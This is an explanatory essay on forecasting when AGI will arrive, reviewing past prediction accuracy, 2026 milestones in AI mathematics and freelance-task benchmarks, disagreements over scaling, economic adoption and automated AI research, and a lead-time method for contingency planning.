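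By August 2026 the group had raised its overall estimate to between 70% and 90%. It had new data, but it had also stopped counting some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores and, with them, the poor SWE-bench result. Part of the increase may therefore come from grading a different set of predictions.

The group also listed misses. Its largest numerical error was in forecasting how prominent AI would be in the public's mind. In the scenario, by mid-2026 China has merged its AI projects into a national effort and the leading American company is secure against criminal gangs and disgruntled employees, but neither had happened. The description of early 2026, headed "Coding Automation", was much more accurate.

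Todd ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts he examined. It even underestimated revenue, forecasting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But the predictions that can be checked so far are the less surprising ones. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. In February, its authors calculated that at a steady 65% of the scenario's pace, this transition would start in late 2027 and end in mid-2029, or run from mid-2028 to mid-2030 if computing power and staff grew more slowly, as they expected. The scenario's accuracy for 2025 and early 2026 is weak evidence about whether the transition will happen at all.

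### Mathematics

Forecasters made their largest known error in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, the median date for AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem or something similar was about 2054, but OpenAI announced a solution to one of these problems on 8 September 2026. The problem was Navier–Stokes, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI had written out the whole result in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

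In October OpenAI released 706 more results at once. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how often prime numbers occur. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written in the language. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checking programs and confirmed it the next day.

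Other forecasters had also thought such results unlikely so soon. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a problem of this kind by December 2027. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the experts gave a 60% chance by 2040, which is about 6% a year if spread evenly, or less than 10% by the end of 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

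The superforecasters' error is harder to excuse. After AI had solved Navier–Stokes, they gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved before the end of the year. This forecast alone doesn't prove poor judgement, since events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. But they still treated the Navier–Stokes solution largely as an exception.

Todd says he had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Many others probably assumed the same, so their errors are closer to one shared mistake than to several independent ones. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict the breakthrough, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". With so many people making predictions, somebody was likely to be right, and one success doesn't make Schmidt a reliable guide to AGI.

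Alessandro Maria Masullo had been circulating a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI, for months before Alpöge's announcement, and mathematicians are still checking the draft. If it is correct, the problem would soon have been solved without AI, and forecasters had misjudged the state of mathematics as well as the state of AI. This caveat doesn't apply to the hundreds of other results.

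### Output and jobs

Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd, who agreed with them, finds that they were right. The volunteers in Epoch AI's analysis expected public concern about technology to grow about fivefold during 2025, but it hardly changed. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who said that AI models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful only at the slower rate people with long timelines predict.

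AI revenue doesn't fit that remark very well, because customers pay for usefulness, and revenue grew faster than either camp expected. The economic forecast was also an easy one, because OpenAI and Anthropic together take in $100 billion a year, roughly a thousandth of world output, which is too little to show up in growth figures. Two more years of fivefold annual growth would bring that share to more than 2%. AI companies may not grow that fast, but the possibility makes it riskier to predict nearly ordinary US growth in 2030, as some respondents in Tetlock's survey did, than it was to predict GDP in 2026.

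### Do these errors carry over to AGI?

Forecasters who underestimated progress on the steps towards AGI may be underestimating progress towards AGI itself, and the evidence favours moving the forecast dates somewhat earlier. How much earlier depends on how closely the abilities used to score past forecasts resemble the abilities that couldn't be scored.

Forecasts of AI progress mostly cover results that are easy to check, such as test scores, proofs and published revenue, because a forecasting question needs a clear answer by a fixed date. AI companies can also train their models on problems with answers that a computer can check, so AI tends to improve fastest in the areas where its progress is easiest to forecast and grade. Skills such as managing a difficult client or deciding which research project to drop have no score to predict. Even RE-Bench, which METR designed to measure the automation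 of AI research, consists of tidy tasks with quick feedback, and Epoch AI warns that a high score doesn't mean AI can do the research itself. *Against credulous AI hype* argues more broadly that few designers of AI tests do the research needed to show that a high score reflects the ability they care about.

Scores can also rise without any gain in ability. Test answers get into the text that companies use to train new models, and *Against credulous AI hype* describes memorisation as a major problem for SWE-bench. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath and has its problems and solutions, except for 50 held-back questions. A forecaster who predicted too low a score may therefore have judged ability more accurately than the score suggests. Sarma and colleagues add that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to tell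 them apart.

None of this explains the proofs. No model could have memorised a solution to Navier–Stokes, because none had been published. The mathematics results are therefore better evidence of ability than any benchmark, but only of ability in mathematics. Williams raises the possibility that the intelligence needed for the Riemann hypothesis doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so AI could solve the hardest problems in those fields and still struggle to plan a wedding.

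### Sixty years of "in twenty years"

Sceptics can point to the record of older predictions. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, dating back to the mid-twentieth century. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions were similar to those of non-experts, and predictions that had already failed were similar to those whose dates had not yet passed.

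This is good evidence that expertise in AI doesn't by itself make someone good at predicting when AGI will arrive, but weaker evidence that forecasts of AGI are always too early. Until AGI arrives, a forecast of it can be proved wrong only by being too early, so any list of failed forecasts compiled before then will contain only that kind of error. Someone who said in 2012 that AGI was 15 to 25 years away was predicting it for between 2027 and 2037, and could still be right.

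The early dates in today's forecasts also don't fit the old pattern of predicting AGI in about twenty years. The Metaculus median is less than four years away. The cautious forecasts do fit. The LEAP experts' median of 2050 was 24 years away when they gave it, and so was the 2047 date from the researchers surveyed in 2023. That may be a coincidence, but people also tend to say "in about twenty years" when they expect something to happen and have no particular reason to name a date.

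Experts have not always erred in the same direction. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 32 milestones in AI Impacts' 2016 survey and found it hard to call the experts' overall view of progress anything but "just right". The run of underestimates in Todd's comparison comes from 18 months of unusually fast AI progress. Moving every AGI date earlier by the size of those errors would assume that forecasters haven't learned from them. Todd says he had corrected his own two mistakes by the end of 2025, and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

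### From tests to paid work

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures work closer to actual jobs. They gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

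It is no longer true that AI does well on tests but can hardly ever finish a real project, though that was a reasonable claim a year ago, in October 2025. Measured in odds, the score improved about 27-fold in 13 months, nearly as fast as the earlier rise on FrontierMath. If it kept improving at that rate, it would reach about 95% around the end of 2027.

There are reasons to expect slower progress. The projects that AI still fails may be hard in ways that more of the same progress won't fix. A 41% success rate on freelance projects also doesn't mean that AI can do 41% of jobs, because a freelance project comes with a written brief and ends with a delivered product, while an employee has to work out what needs doing, deal with colleagues and stay responsible for the result. A client who used the best agent for every project would also have had to spot and redo nearly six in ten. AI is still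 far from AGI by the LEAP definition, which requires it to do 90% of the desk work in every office occupation.

A good record on short-range forecasts isn't enough to tell whose AGI date to believe. When Epoch AI split its volunteers into those who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later, the two groups were about equally accurate. The people with later dates did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Epoch AI's explanation is that people can agree on how fast scores will rise and still disagree about what the scores mean. Its example is Lifland, whose median for AGI was then about 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. A crucial difference between them is how much they think one can infer from rising benchmark scores about how far away AGI is.

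## Why do informed people disagree by decades?

Lifland and Erdil could agree on next year's test scores and on a definition of AGI, and still forecast its arrival decades apart. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. They identify three questions behind the gap: whether present methods can reach AGI or somebody has to invent a new one, how quickly a capable system will change the economy, and whether progress will speed up sharply or run into other limits when AI does much of the work of AI research.

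### The company leaders

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, shortened his timeline for AGI during 2026. In April he said AGI was very likely within five years and named computing power as the biggest bottleneck (澎湃新闻, *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现*, 2026). In June he said he expected it around 2030, give or take a year (InternetUA, *AGI може з’явитися до 2030 року*, 2026). In October he told *The Wall Street Journal* that it was two to three years away, which means late 2028 to late 2029.

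Demis Hassabis sets a high bar for AGI, which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* describes a test Hassabis has proposed, in which developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911, then see whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis also doesn't think the work is nearly finished. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) mentions several technical limits that DeepMind still has to overcome.

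Dario Amodei of Anthropic said at Davos in January 2026 that models would perform like Nobel laureates across multiple fields in one to two years. He expects AI that is good at coding and research to build the next generation of AI, so his date depends heavily on AI speeding up its own development.

OpenAI's leaders have made the strongest claims. Sam Altman said in July that the singularity had arrived (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). In August he expected OpenAI to have an internal system by the end of the year that "can be called AGI", in the words of a Japanese headline (Ledge.ai, *OpenAIアルトマンCEO、年末までに「AGIと呼べる」内部システムを持つ見通し*, 2026). When the company released GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that the model had reached AGI but left users to decide (Fried, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says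 as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

In *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, Franzen (2026) connects this claim to the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires a system to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Astra's score of about 21% on the Remote Labor Index is hard to reconcile with that definition. According to a report quoted by Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Brockman himself called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He also said that AGI no longer triggers anything in a contract. An earlier agreement with Microsoft had attached consequences to the term. Without them, OpenAI can use it more freely, and Siegler regards it as marketing.

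Brockman and Hassabis spoke seven weeks apart, and one thought AGI had arrived while the other thought it was two or three years off. They disagreed mostly because they had different standards for what counts as AGI.

All of these people lead companies that sell AI and need investors to pay for computing power. Hassabis also runs Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that raised $2.1 billion in May. 80,000 Hours thinks their views still deserve some weight, because they see the next generation of systems before anyone else and were among the most accurate about recent progress. It guesses that progress will be slower than they expect, perhaps by only a few years.

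Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta invest more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure, whereas Cyc, the most ambitious single project of the 1980s AI boom, received about $500 million over a decade. Some people treat the companies' spending as separate evidence that AGI is close, but Sarma and colleagues warn that this reasoning is partly circular, since the firms that invest the most often make the boldest forecasts. A firm may also spend because it fears a rival will build AGI first, whether or not it believes AGI is close.

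Commercial interest can't be the whole explanation for early dates. Kokotajlo doesn't sell AI, and his dates are about as early as theirs.

### Are present methods enough?

The case that they are starts from scaling laws. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, including Amodei, found that a language model's error in predicting the next word falls smoothly as developers use more computation, data and model parameters. For computation, the relationship is roughly

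error ∝ computation^(−0.05)

Ten times as much computation cuts the error by about 11%, and halving the error takes about a million times as much. Computation in the largest training runs has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. At that rate, computation alone would halve the error in roughly eight to ten years, and better algorithms would shorten that time.

People who think present methods are enough point out that this pattern has held over many orders of magnitude, and that nobody has a principled reason to expect it to stop at a particular size. They also think models are learning something general, because the same training improves their performance in coding, medicine and mathematics together.

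But the formula only gives the error for a given amount of computation, not what a model with that error can do. Suppose a task has ten steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes about 11% of such tasks. At 95% per step it finishes 60%, and at 99% it finishes 90%. Steady improvement can therefore look like a sudden new ability. Sarma and colleagues cite research which found that some apparent jumps in ability disappear when researchers score answers on a finer scale. That finding makes progress look more predictable, but nobody can tell from it how low the error has to go for AGI.

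Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks training systems to predict text is the wrong method. He argues that such systems have no model of the physical world, no senses and no real ability to plan. His proposed alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, would learn by observing the world and predicting it in abstract terms, without generating every word or pixel. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzle tests, makes a different objection. He measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns a new skill, so an AI that needed an enormous number of examples to become good at something hasn't shown much intelligence.

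In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said AGI was "a decade away" and listed more practical faults. Among other things, he said, AI agents couldn't use computers well enough and couldn't keep learning, so a user couldn't tell them something and expect them to remember it. He expected researchers to solve these problems, but thought it would take about ten years.

Many researchers share the doubt about scaling. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about a method rather than a date, though the figure is often cited as evidence that AGI is far away. Someone who expects a better method in 2029 and AGI in 2031 would have answered "unlikely". What counts as "current approaches" also changes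 over time. Companies have added training on problems with checkable answers, long chains of reasoning before a reply, and tools such as web browsers. If a mixture of these produces AGI in 2030, the 76% could fairly say that scaling alone didn't produce it.

The best-known critics of present methods don't forecast very late dates. In October 2024 LeCun said that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", though he thought it might take much longer. His main range therefore ends around 2034, and Karpathy's decade ends in 2035. Hassabis's latest dates are only six or seven years earlier. Dates in the 2050s or later come from people who think deep learning, the technology behind current AI systems, has limits that a few improvements won't remove. Sarma and colleagues place the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus towards this end of the debate.

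### What the results of 2026 tested

Some of these objections have weakened. Computer use was on Karpathy's list of faults, and Astra now works directly inside ordinary software. OpenAI says it can lay out a circuit board in one program and draft a tax return in another. Fried cautions that it is still unclear how well Astra does such work without critical errors, and the Remote Labor Index suggests that it often fails. Still, computer use has improved a good deal in just one year of his ten-year estimate.

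It is hard to maintain that AI can't have new ideas when OpenAI's models have solved Navier–Stokes and Claude, working with the mathematician Levent Alpöge, has proved the Riemann hypothesis. These results matter more for a bolder argument, that present systems can't make conceptual leaps and so couldn't even invent the method that would replace them. On this view, AGI has to wait for human inspiration, however much research is automated. A defender could reply that a computer can check a proof but nobody can check a new AI architecture without building and training it. That is true, but it shows only that new architectures are expensive to test, not that AI can't think of them.

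A shortage of text hasn't stopped progress either. One estimate in Sarma and colleagues' review is that language models will use up the stock of high-quality public human text between 2026 and 2032. We have reached the early end of that range, but METR found that Anthropic's models improved faster after October 2025. This may be because training on problems with checkable answers requires less human writing.

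These results don't test the complaint that models fail to learn on the job. After a few months at a firm, a new employee knows which clients need a phone call and which colleague's figures to double-check. A model that can prove a theorem in a day may still have to reread all its notes at the start of each session. Hassabis's dates look reasonable if this problem is easy to solve, while Karpathy's look reasonable if solving it requires a new kind of system.

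### AI as normal technology

In "AI as Normal Technology" (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They distinguish between inventing methods, developing useful products, and the slow process in which people and organisations change how they work. Fast progress in a laboratory speeds up only the first.

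Their favourite precedent is the electric factory. In 1990 the economic historian Paul David explained why electricity took so long to raise productivity. Early adopters often replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. This saved some fuel but changed little else. The large gains came mostly in the 1920s, after factories fitted each machine with its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of crowding them around a shaft, and could use lighter, single-storey buildings. A firm with a working steam plant had good reason to wait until the plant wore out before switching.

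Someone who applies this to AI would say that most firms in 2026 have adopted the technology without redesigning their work around it. For example, a lawyer uses a model to draft a contract, then sends it through the same five approvals as before. Regulators, liability rules, unions and customers can slow the redesign, and changes to physical work also require robots and construction.

Software spreads faster than electric motors did, and ChatGPT's early growth was extraordinary. Narayanan and Kapoor's side replies that chatbot sign-ups are a poor measure of how deeply a firm has changed. A better argument for rapid change is that AI, unlike electricity, could help firms adopt it. A sufficiently capable AI could study a firm's procedures, rewrite its software, train its staff and learn on the job. It could also help a new competitor start without the old procedures.

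That would remove only some of the delay. An AI might rebuild a bank's computer systems in a week, but it can't grant the bank a licence to use them or accept legal blame for a bad loan. New firms don't have to wait for old buildings to wear out, but in medicine or banking they still need permission. The reply is therefore much stronger for software and consulting than for hospitals.

So far the measurements fit either view. Consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used GPT-4 completed more tasks and did them better when the tasks suited the model, but did substantially worse when the tasks didn't. METR found in early 2025 that experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Its later estimate of a 1.04- to 1.2-fold speed-up suggests that the tools now make programmers faster. A Danish study found minimal effects on the labour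 market through early 2024. In the United States, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, and in August 2026 they put such workers' employment 19% below that of their peers.

Economists would also expect flat national statistics in the early years of a major technology. Firms spend time and money on reorganising, most of which isn't recorded as investment, so measured productivity can stagnate or dip before it rises, a pattern known as the productivity J-curve. During the early part of the curve, the statistics look just as they would if the technology were having little effect.

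Altman has moved towards Narayanan and Kapoor on this point. 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026) summarises, in Chinese, an August 2026 interview in which he admitted that after GPT-4 he had expected the software industry to change quickly, and had underestimated economic and human inertia. He still clicks through his email and copies and pastes text by hand, although his company sells a tool that could do much of this.

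### What economists forecast

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Chicago Fed working paper on growth, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these disagreements. They asked five groups, from academic economists to the general public, to forecast the US economy for 2030 and 2050 and then give probabilities for three levels of AI progress by 2030. Respondents then forecast the economy again, assuming in turn that each level had been reached.

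| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells | Years of research take months or even days |
| Software | Half of freelance jobs that take an experienced person a day | Almost all freelance jobs that take five days | Better than every freelance engineer |
| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Wash dishes as quickly as people | Help in any home or factory |

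An ability counted only if AI matched a person on cost and reliability. The researchers also reminded respondents that regulation and practical difficulties could delay the use of AI.

Economists gave, on average, a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid progress, but the median growth forecast was only 2.5% a year. If progress was rapid, they expected annual growth of 3.5% by 2050 and a fall in the share of adults in the labour force from 62% to 55%. Across the expert groups, forecast growth in this scenario was around 4%, and respondents attributed about half the fall in participation to AI, or roughly ten million jobs. Economists also expected the richest tenth of households to hold 80% of wealth.

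These would be big changes, but America has had similar ones before, including growth that fast after the Second World War. An economy growing at 3.5% a year doubles in 20 years, compared with 28 years at 2.5%. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano used "slow takeoff" for a world where output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, so even in his slow case, growth is more than five times the rate economists forecast for rapid AI progress.

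Academic models cover a similar range. Daron Acemoglu calculates that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term, because most of the exposed tasks are low in value or hard to automate reliably. Aghion and Bunel estimate 0.5 to 1.3 points. Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu give roughly even odds to explosive growth by 2100 if AI is developed that can broadly substitute for human labour. Erdil expects AGI to take a long time but thinks its effects could then be enormous, while many economists expect impressive AI by 2030 but modest effects for decades.

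Economists who expect explosive growth argue that labour is scarce because people take twenty years to raise. If machines can do the work, firms can build more of them, use the income from their output to pay for still more, and have some of them do research. Economists who expect less growth reply that the parts of the economy AI can't enter will hold back the rest, just as a hospital with free diagnoses would still be limited by its number of beds.

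Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about long-run outcomes came mainly from different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, rather than how fast AI would progress.

| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if progress is rapid | Growth otherwise | Expected growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 3.5% | 2% | 2.15% |
| B | 40% | 3.5% | 2% | 2.6% |
| C | 10% | 15% | 2% | 3.3% |

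A and B disagree sharply about AI progress, but their growth forecasts differ by less than half a percentage point. C agrees with A about progress, but their growth forecasts are more than a percentage point apart.

The finding is evidence against the view that economists have overlooked how good AI is getting, but it depends partly on the scenarios. Two people can both assume rapid progress while one pictures AI in 2050 that only just fits the description and the other pictures AI far beyond it. Their growth forecasts would then differ because they expect different abilities, but the calculation would count this as a disagreement about economics. The survey also predates METR's November results. An AI that completes week-long software tasks half the time has probably already passed the software part of the slow scenario, although tests with tidy tasks overstate its ability and robots are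 much further behind.

Opinions about policy differ too. Of the economists, 71.8% supported retraining for workers affected by AI, 37.4% a universal basic income and 13.7% a job guarantee. The public supported all three.

### Will AI speed up AI research?

If AI takes over research before it reaches AGI, the remaining progress to AGI could happen very quickly. People have argued about this possibility since the 1960s, often meaning different things by "takeoff". Christiano defines it in terms of the economy, while Nick Bostrom looks at the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, which he calls fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months to years, and slow if it takes decades or longer. A laboratory could therefore go through a fast takeoff in Bostrom's sense while national output barely changed.

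Christiano expects continuous acceleration, in which AI speeds up research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically, and outsiders see the effects at each stage. Others think that once AI can do most of the research, companies could make years of progress in months without releasing anything. Still others expect scarce chips, slow experiments or increasingly hard problems to hold progress back, so that superintelligence could come a decade or more after AI research is fully automated.

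Whether the feedback loop speeds up or fades depends on which of two effects is stronger. Better software lets the same chips do more AI research, but researchers find the easy improvements first, so each doubling of software efficiency takes more research than the last. The table uses made-up numbers and assumes that the first doubling takes a year and the stock of chips stays the same.

| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Research done after each doubling, compared with before | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for five doublings |
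|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 2 times | 0.8 times | 3.4 years |
| 1.6 times | 1.4 times | 1.13 times | 6.5 years |
| 2.5 times | 2 times | 1.25 times | 8.2 years |

In the first row, twice as much AI labour produces twice as much research, and progress accelerates. In the second row, the problems are just as hard, but the extra AI researchers have to wait for the same chips to run their experiments, so twice the labour produces only 1.4 times the research, and progress slows. Companies keep buying chips, which speeds up progress in every row, but the example shows why people who agree about how good AI researchers will be can expect opposite outcomes.

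Tasks that only people can do also limit how much AI can speed up work. If programming takes half of a project's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the project goes only twice as fast. METR estimates that AI has made progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast, which by the same arithmetic means it has removed roughly 41% of the time the work would have taken. To make progress five times as fast, AI would have to remove 80% of that time, including much of what people spend judging which experiments to run.

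In early 2026 Sarma and colleagues found only limited evidence of automated AI research, most of it from company researchers describing their own work. They also warned that automation might only keep progress at its old pace as problems get harder. METR's investigation partly answers these doubts, because it found that the models themselves were improving faster, not only that researchers were busier. It supports Christiano's expectation that modest acceleration comes first, but it doesn't show which row of the table applies, since a 1.7-fold speed-up could be the beginning of a steep curve or close to its top.

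### From answers to dates

A rough calculation shows how much the answers matter. Suppose three people treat the pace of progress before October 2025 as normal. One thinks AGI is 5 years away at that pace, another 10, and a sceptic 30. The table gives the date each would forecast, counting from the end of 2026, if AI sped up progress by a constant factor from then on.

| Distance at the old pace | No speed-up | 1.7 times as fast | 5 times as fast |
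|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | end of 2031 | late 2029 | end of 2027 |
| 10 years | end of 2036 | late 2032 | end of 2028 |
| 30 years | end of 2056 | mid-2044 | end of 2032 |

If automation doesn't speed up research, the optimist's and the sceptic's forecasts are 25 years apart. If it makes research five times faster, the gap shrinks to five years, and even the sceptic's date falls in the early 2030s. So someone who doubts present methods can keep a date in the 2050s only by also doubting that automation will speed up research this much. That position is coherent, particularly for someone who thinks AI can't easily find or test the missing idea.

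Several combinations of assumptions lead to a forecast of AGI in the early 2030s. AGI could be close and progress steady, or it could be ten years away at the old pace but arrive sooner because the current speed-up continues. Planners concerned with jobs or national output also have to add the time firms take to adopt the technology.

Sarma and colleagues link each general position to a range of dates. The last column adds observations that ought to change a holder's mind.

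| Position | Dates | What should move its holders |
|---|---|---|
| Present methods are nearly enough, and AI speeds up research (Amodei) | AGI in the late 2020s to early 2030s | Later, if training runs costing $10 billion or more bring higher test scores but little improvement on unfamiliar problems, or if the speed-up at AI companies fades |
| Present methods need a few new ideas (LeCun, Karpathy) | AGI in the mid-2030s to 2040s | Earlier, if an AI can learn an unfamiliar job over several months and keep what it learns |
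| Deep learning has fundamental limits (Marcus) | AGI in the 2050s or later | Earlier, if AI reliably solves long problems about cause and effect that don't resemble its training |
| Firms and institutions will change slowly (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later, whenever AGI arrives | Earlier, if whole industries reorganise within a few years and national productivity growth rises well above its usual rate |

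The observations in the first three rows could come within a few years, although AI companies hold most of the data on how much of their research they have automated. The last disagreement will probably take longest to settle. Weak productivity figures in 2030 would fit both a technology that spreads slowly and one whose effects are about to grow rapidly. Sarma and colleagues think it may not be possible to tell which until AI systems are far more capable than today's.

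## How can an uncertain date be turned into a contingency plan?

Organisations can't put off planning until the experts agree. In *Broad timelines*, Ord argues that the uncertainty about dates will probably last until the events are imminent, when only the bluntest responses will still be possible. He also warns against using the uncertainty to justify picking whichever credible date is most convenient. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and carries on as if it won't erupt because the experts find that credible too.

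Planners in other fields have long dealt with uncertain dates. *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* (Ramsbottom and Reeder, 2008) describes how engineers prepared a hundred-year flood plan for London without knowing how fast the sea would rise. For each cause of flooding, they chose something to measure, such as the sea level at Southend, and a threshold at which the existing defences would no longer be good enough. They then chose a response and estimated its lead time, the number of years needed to plan and build it. To set the deadline for a decision, they counted back that many years from the date when they expected the sea to reach the threshold.

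Suppose the sea will probably reach a threshold in 2060 but could reach it in 2050, and new walls take 15 years to build. Counting back from the best estimate of 2060 gives a decision date of 2045. The engineers' method counts back from 2050, the early end of the range, which gives 2035.

The lead times can be wrong too. The Environment Agency moved the deadline for choosing a long-term replacement for the Thames Barrier from 2050 to 2040, to leave enough time for planning and approval, according to its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. It also raised the planning time for some of the walls from 5 years to between 10 and 15. An organisation that has never reorganised itself around a new technology will probably also underestimate how long that takes.

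Planning for AGI is harder than planning for sea-level rise in two ways. Sea level is a single number that changes slowly, so the Environment Agency can check its indicators every five years and update its plan every ten, as its *Taking an adaptive approach* explains. Sarma and colleagues think even annual assessments will be too slow if AI becomes transformative in the late 2020s. There is also no agreed way to measure AGI.

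### From a list of decisions to a date

The method starts with decisions the organisation has to make anyway. An invented company that writes technical manuals might list these.

| Decision | How AGI would upset it | Time before the decision pays off or can be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Sign an office lease | The company needs far fewer desks | 10 years, or 5 with a break clause |
| Train new graduates | The work they are learning disappears | 4 years |
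| Agree fixed-price contracts | Customers find much cheaper suppliers | 3 years |
| Move old records into a system that AI can use | Competitors with usable records adopt AI first | 2 years |

The next step is to choose which date in a forecast to plan for. The median is the right choice only if being a year late costs the same as being a year early. If the two costs are constant from year to year, the best target is

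chance of arrival by the target date = cost of a year early ÷ (cost of a year early + cost of a year late)

Moving the target a year later saves a year of idle preparation if AGI hasn't arrived, but adds a year of losses if it has. The best date is the one where the expected saving equals the expected loss. If being a year late costs three times as much as being a year early, the formula gives 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or 25%, so the company should be ready by the date at which AGI has a 25% chance of having arrived.

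| Cost of a year late, compared with a year early | Date to plan for | Researchers surveyed in 2023 | Metaculus, July–October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% date | 2047 | November 2030 |
| Three times as much | 25% date | about 2033 | March 2028 |

The two groups' median dates are about sixteen years apart, but their 25% dates differ by only about five. An organisation with a lot to lose by being late therefore has less need to decide which group is right.

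The company then subtracts its lead time, which is the two years it needs to move its records. It has to decide by about 2031 on the researchers' figures. On the Metaculus figures it should have decided in March 2026, so it should start now or find a faster method. These dates are for when a capable system exists. A company that expects its customers to take three years to adopt one can add those years if it has a reason for that estimate.

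### When disagreement about the date matters

Many decisions come down to a single payment. Suppose a firm would lose 10 million if AGI-level systems were in use in its market by 2033, and that it can prevent the loss by preparing now. All the numbers are invented. Preparation is worth buying if

chance of the loss > cost of preparation ÷ size of the loss

Preparation that costs 0.5 million is worthwhile when the chance is above 5%, while preparation that costs 3 million is worthwhile only above 30%. People use the same rule to decide whether a weather forecast justifies a precaution.

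The surveyed researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 20–25% chance of arriving by the early 2030s, while Metaculus participants in spring 2026 gave general AI about a 50% chance by early 2033. The table shows what the firm gains on average after paying for preparation.

| Chance of the loss | Preparation costs 0.5 million | Preparation costs 3 million |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (survey, low end) | gains 1.5 million | loses 1 million |
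| 25% (survey, high end) | gains 2 million | loses 0.5 million |
| 50% (platform) | gains 4.5 million | gains 2 million |

If preparation costs 0.5 million, the firm should prepare whichever group it believes, and it would waste any money it spent on working out which is right. At 3 million, the decision depends on the forecast. The firm can take a weighted average of the 22.5% forecast and Metaculus's 50% instead of choosing one. Preparing is then worth the cost once Metaculus gets a little more than a quarter of the weight. Metaculus forecasts have since risen to more than 60% by 2033, which doesn't change the comparison.

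The example assumes that preparation removes the whole loss. If it removes only half, the thresholds double to 10% and 60%. The example also assumes that a capable system, once it exists, will be in use in the firm's market by 2033. If the chance of that is 60%, the survey figure falls to 12–15% and the platform figure to 30%. With both corrections, only the cheap preparation is still worth its cost, whichever forecast the firm uses.

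Other corrections favour preparing. A firm that writes manuals could lose its customers to something much less capable than high-level machine intelligence. If a 10 million loss would bankrupt the firm, it may reasonably pay more than the average loss to avoid it, as people do when they insure a house. Preparation may also be useful even if AGI doesn't arrive. If 1 million of the 3 million goes on software the firm needs anyway, the real cost is 2 million and the threshold drops to 20%, the bottom of the survey range.

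### Waiting for a warning

The calculation so far assumes that the firm must spend the 3 million now or not at all. Suppose instead that it can wait until the end of 2028 and spend the money only if a warning sign has appeared. The table shows the calculation for two views of the date, again with invented numbers.

| | Later dates | Earlier dates |
|---|---|---|
| Loss comes too soon for a firm that waited | 5% | 15% |
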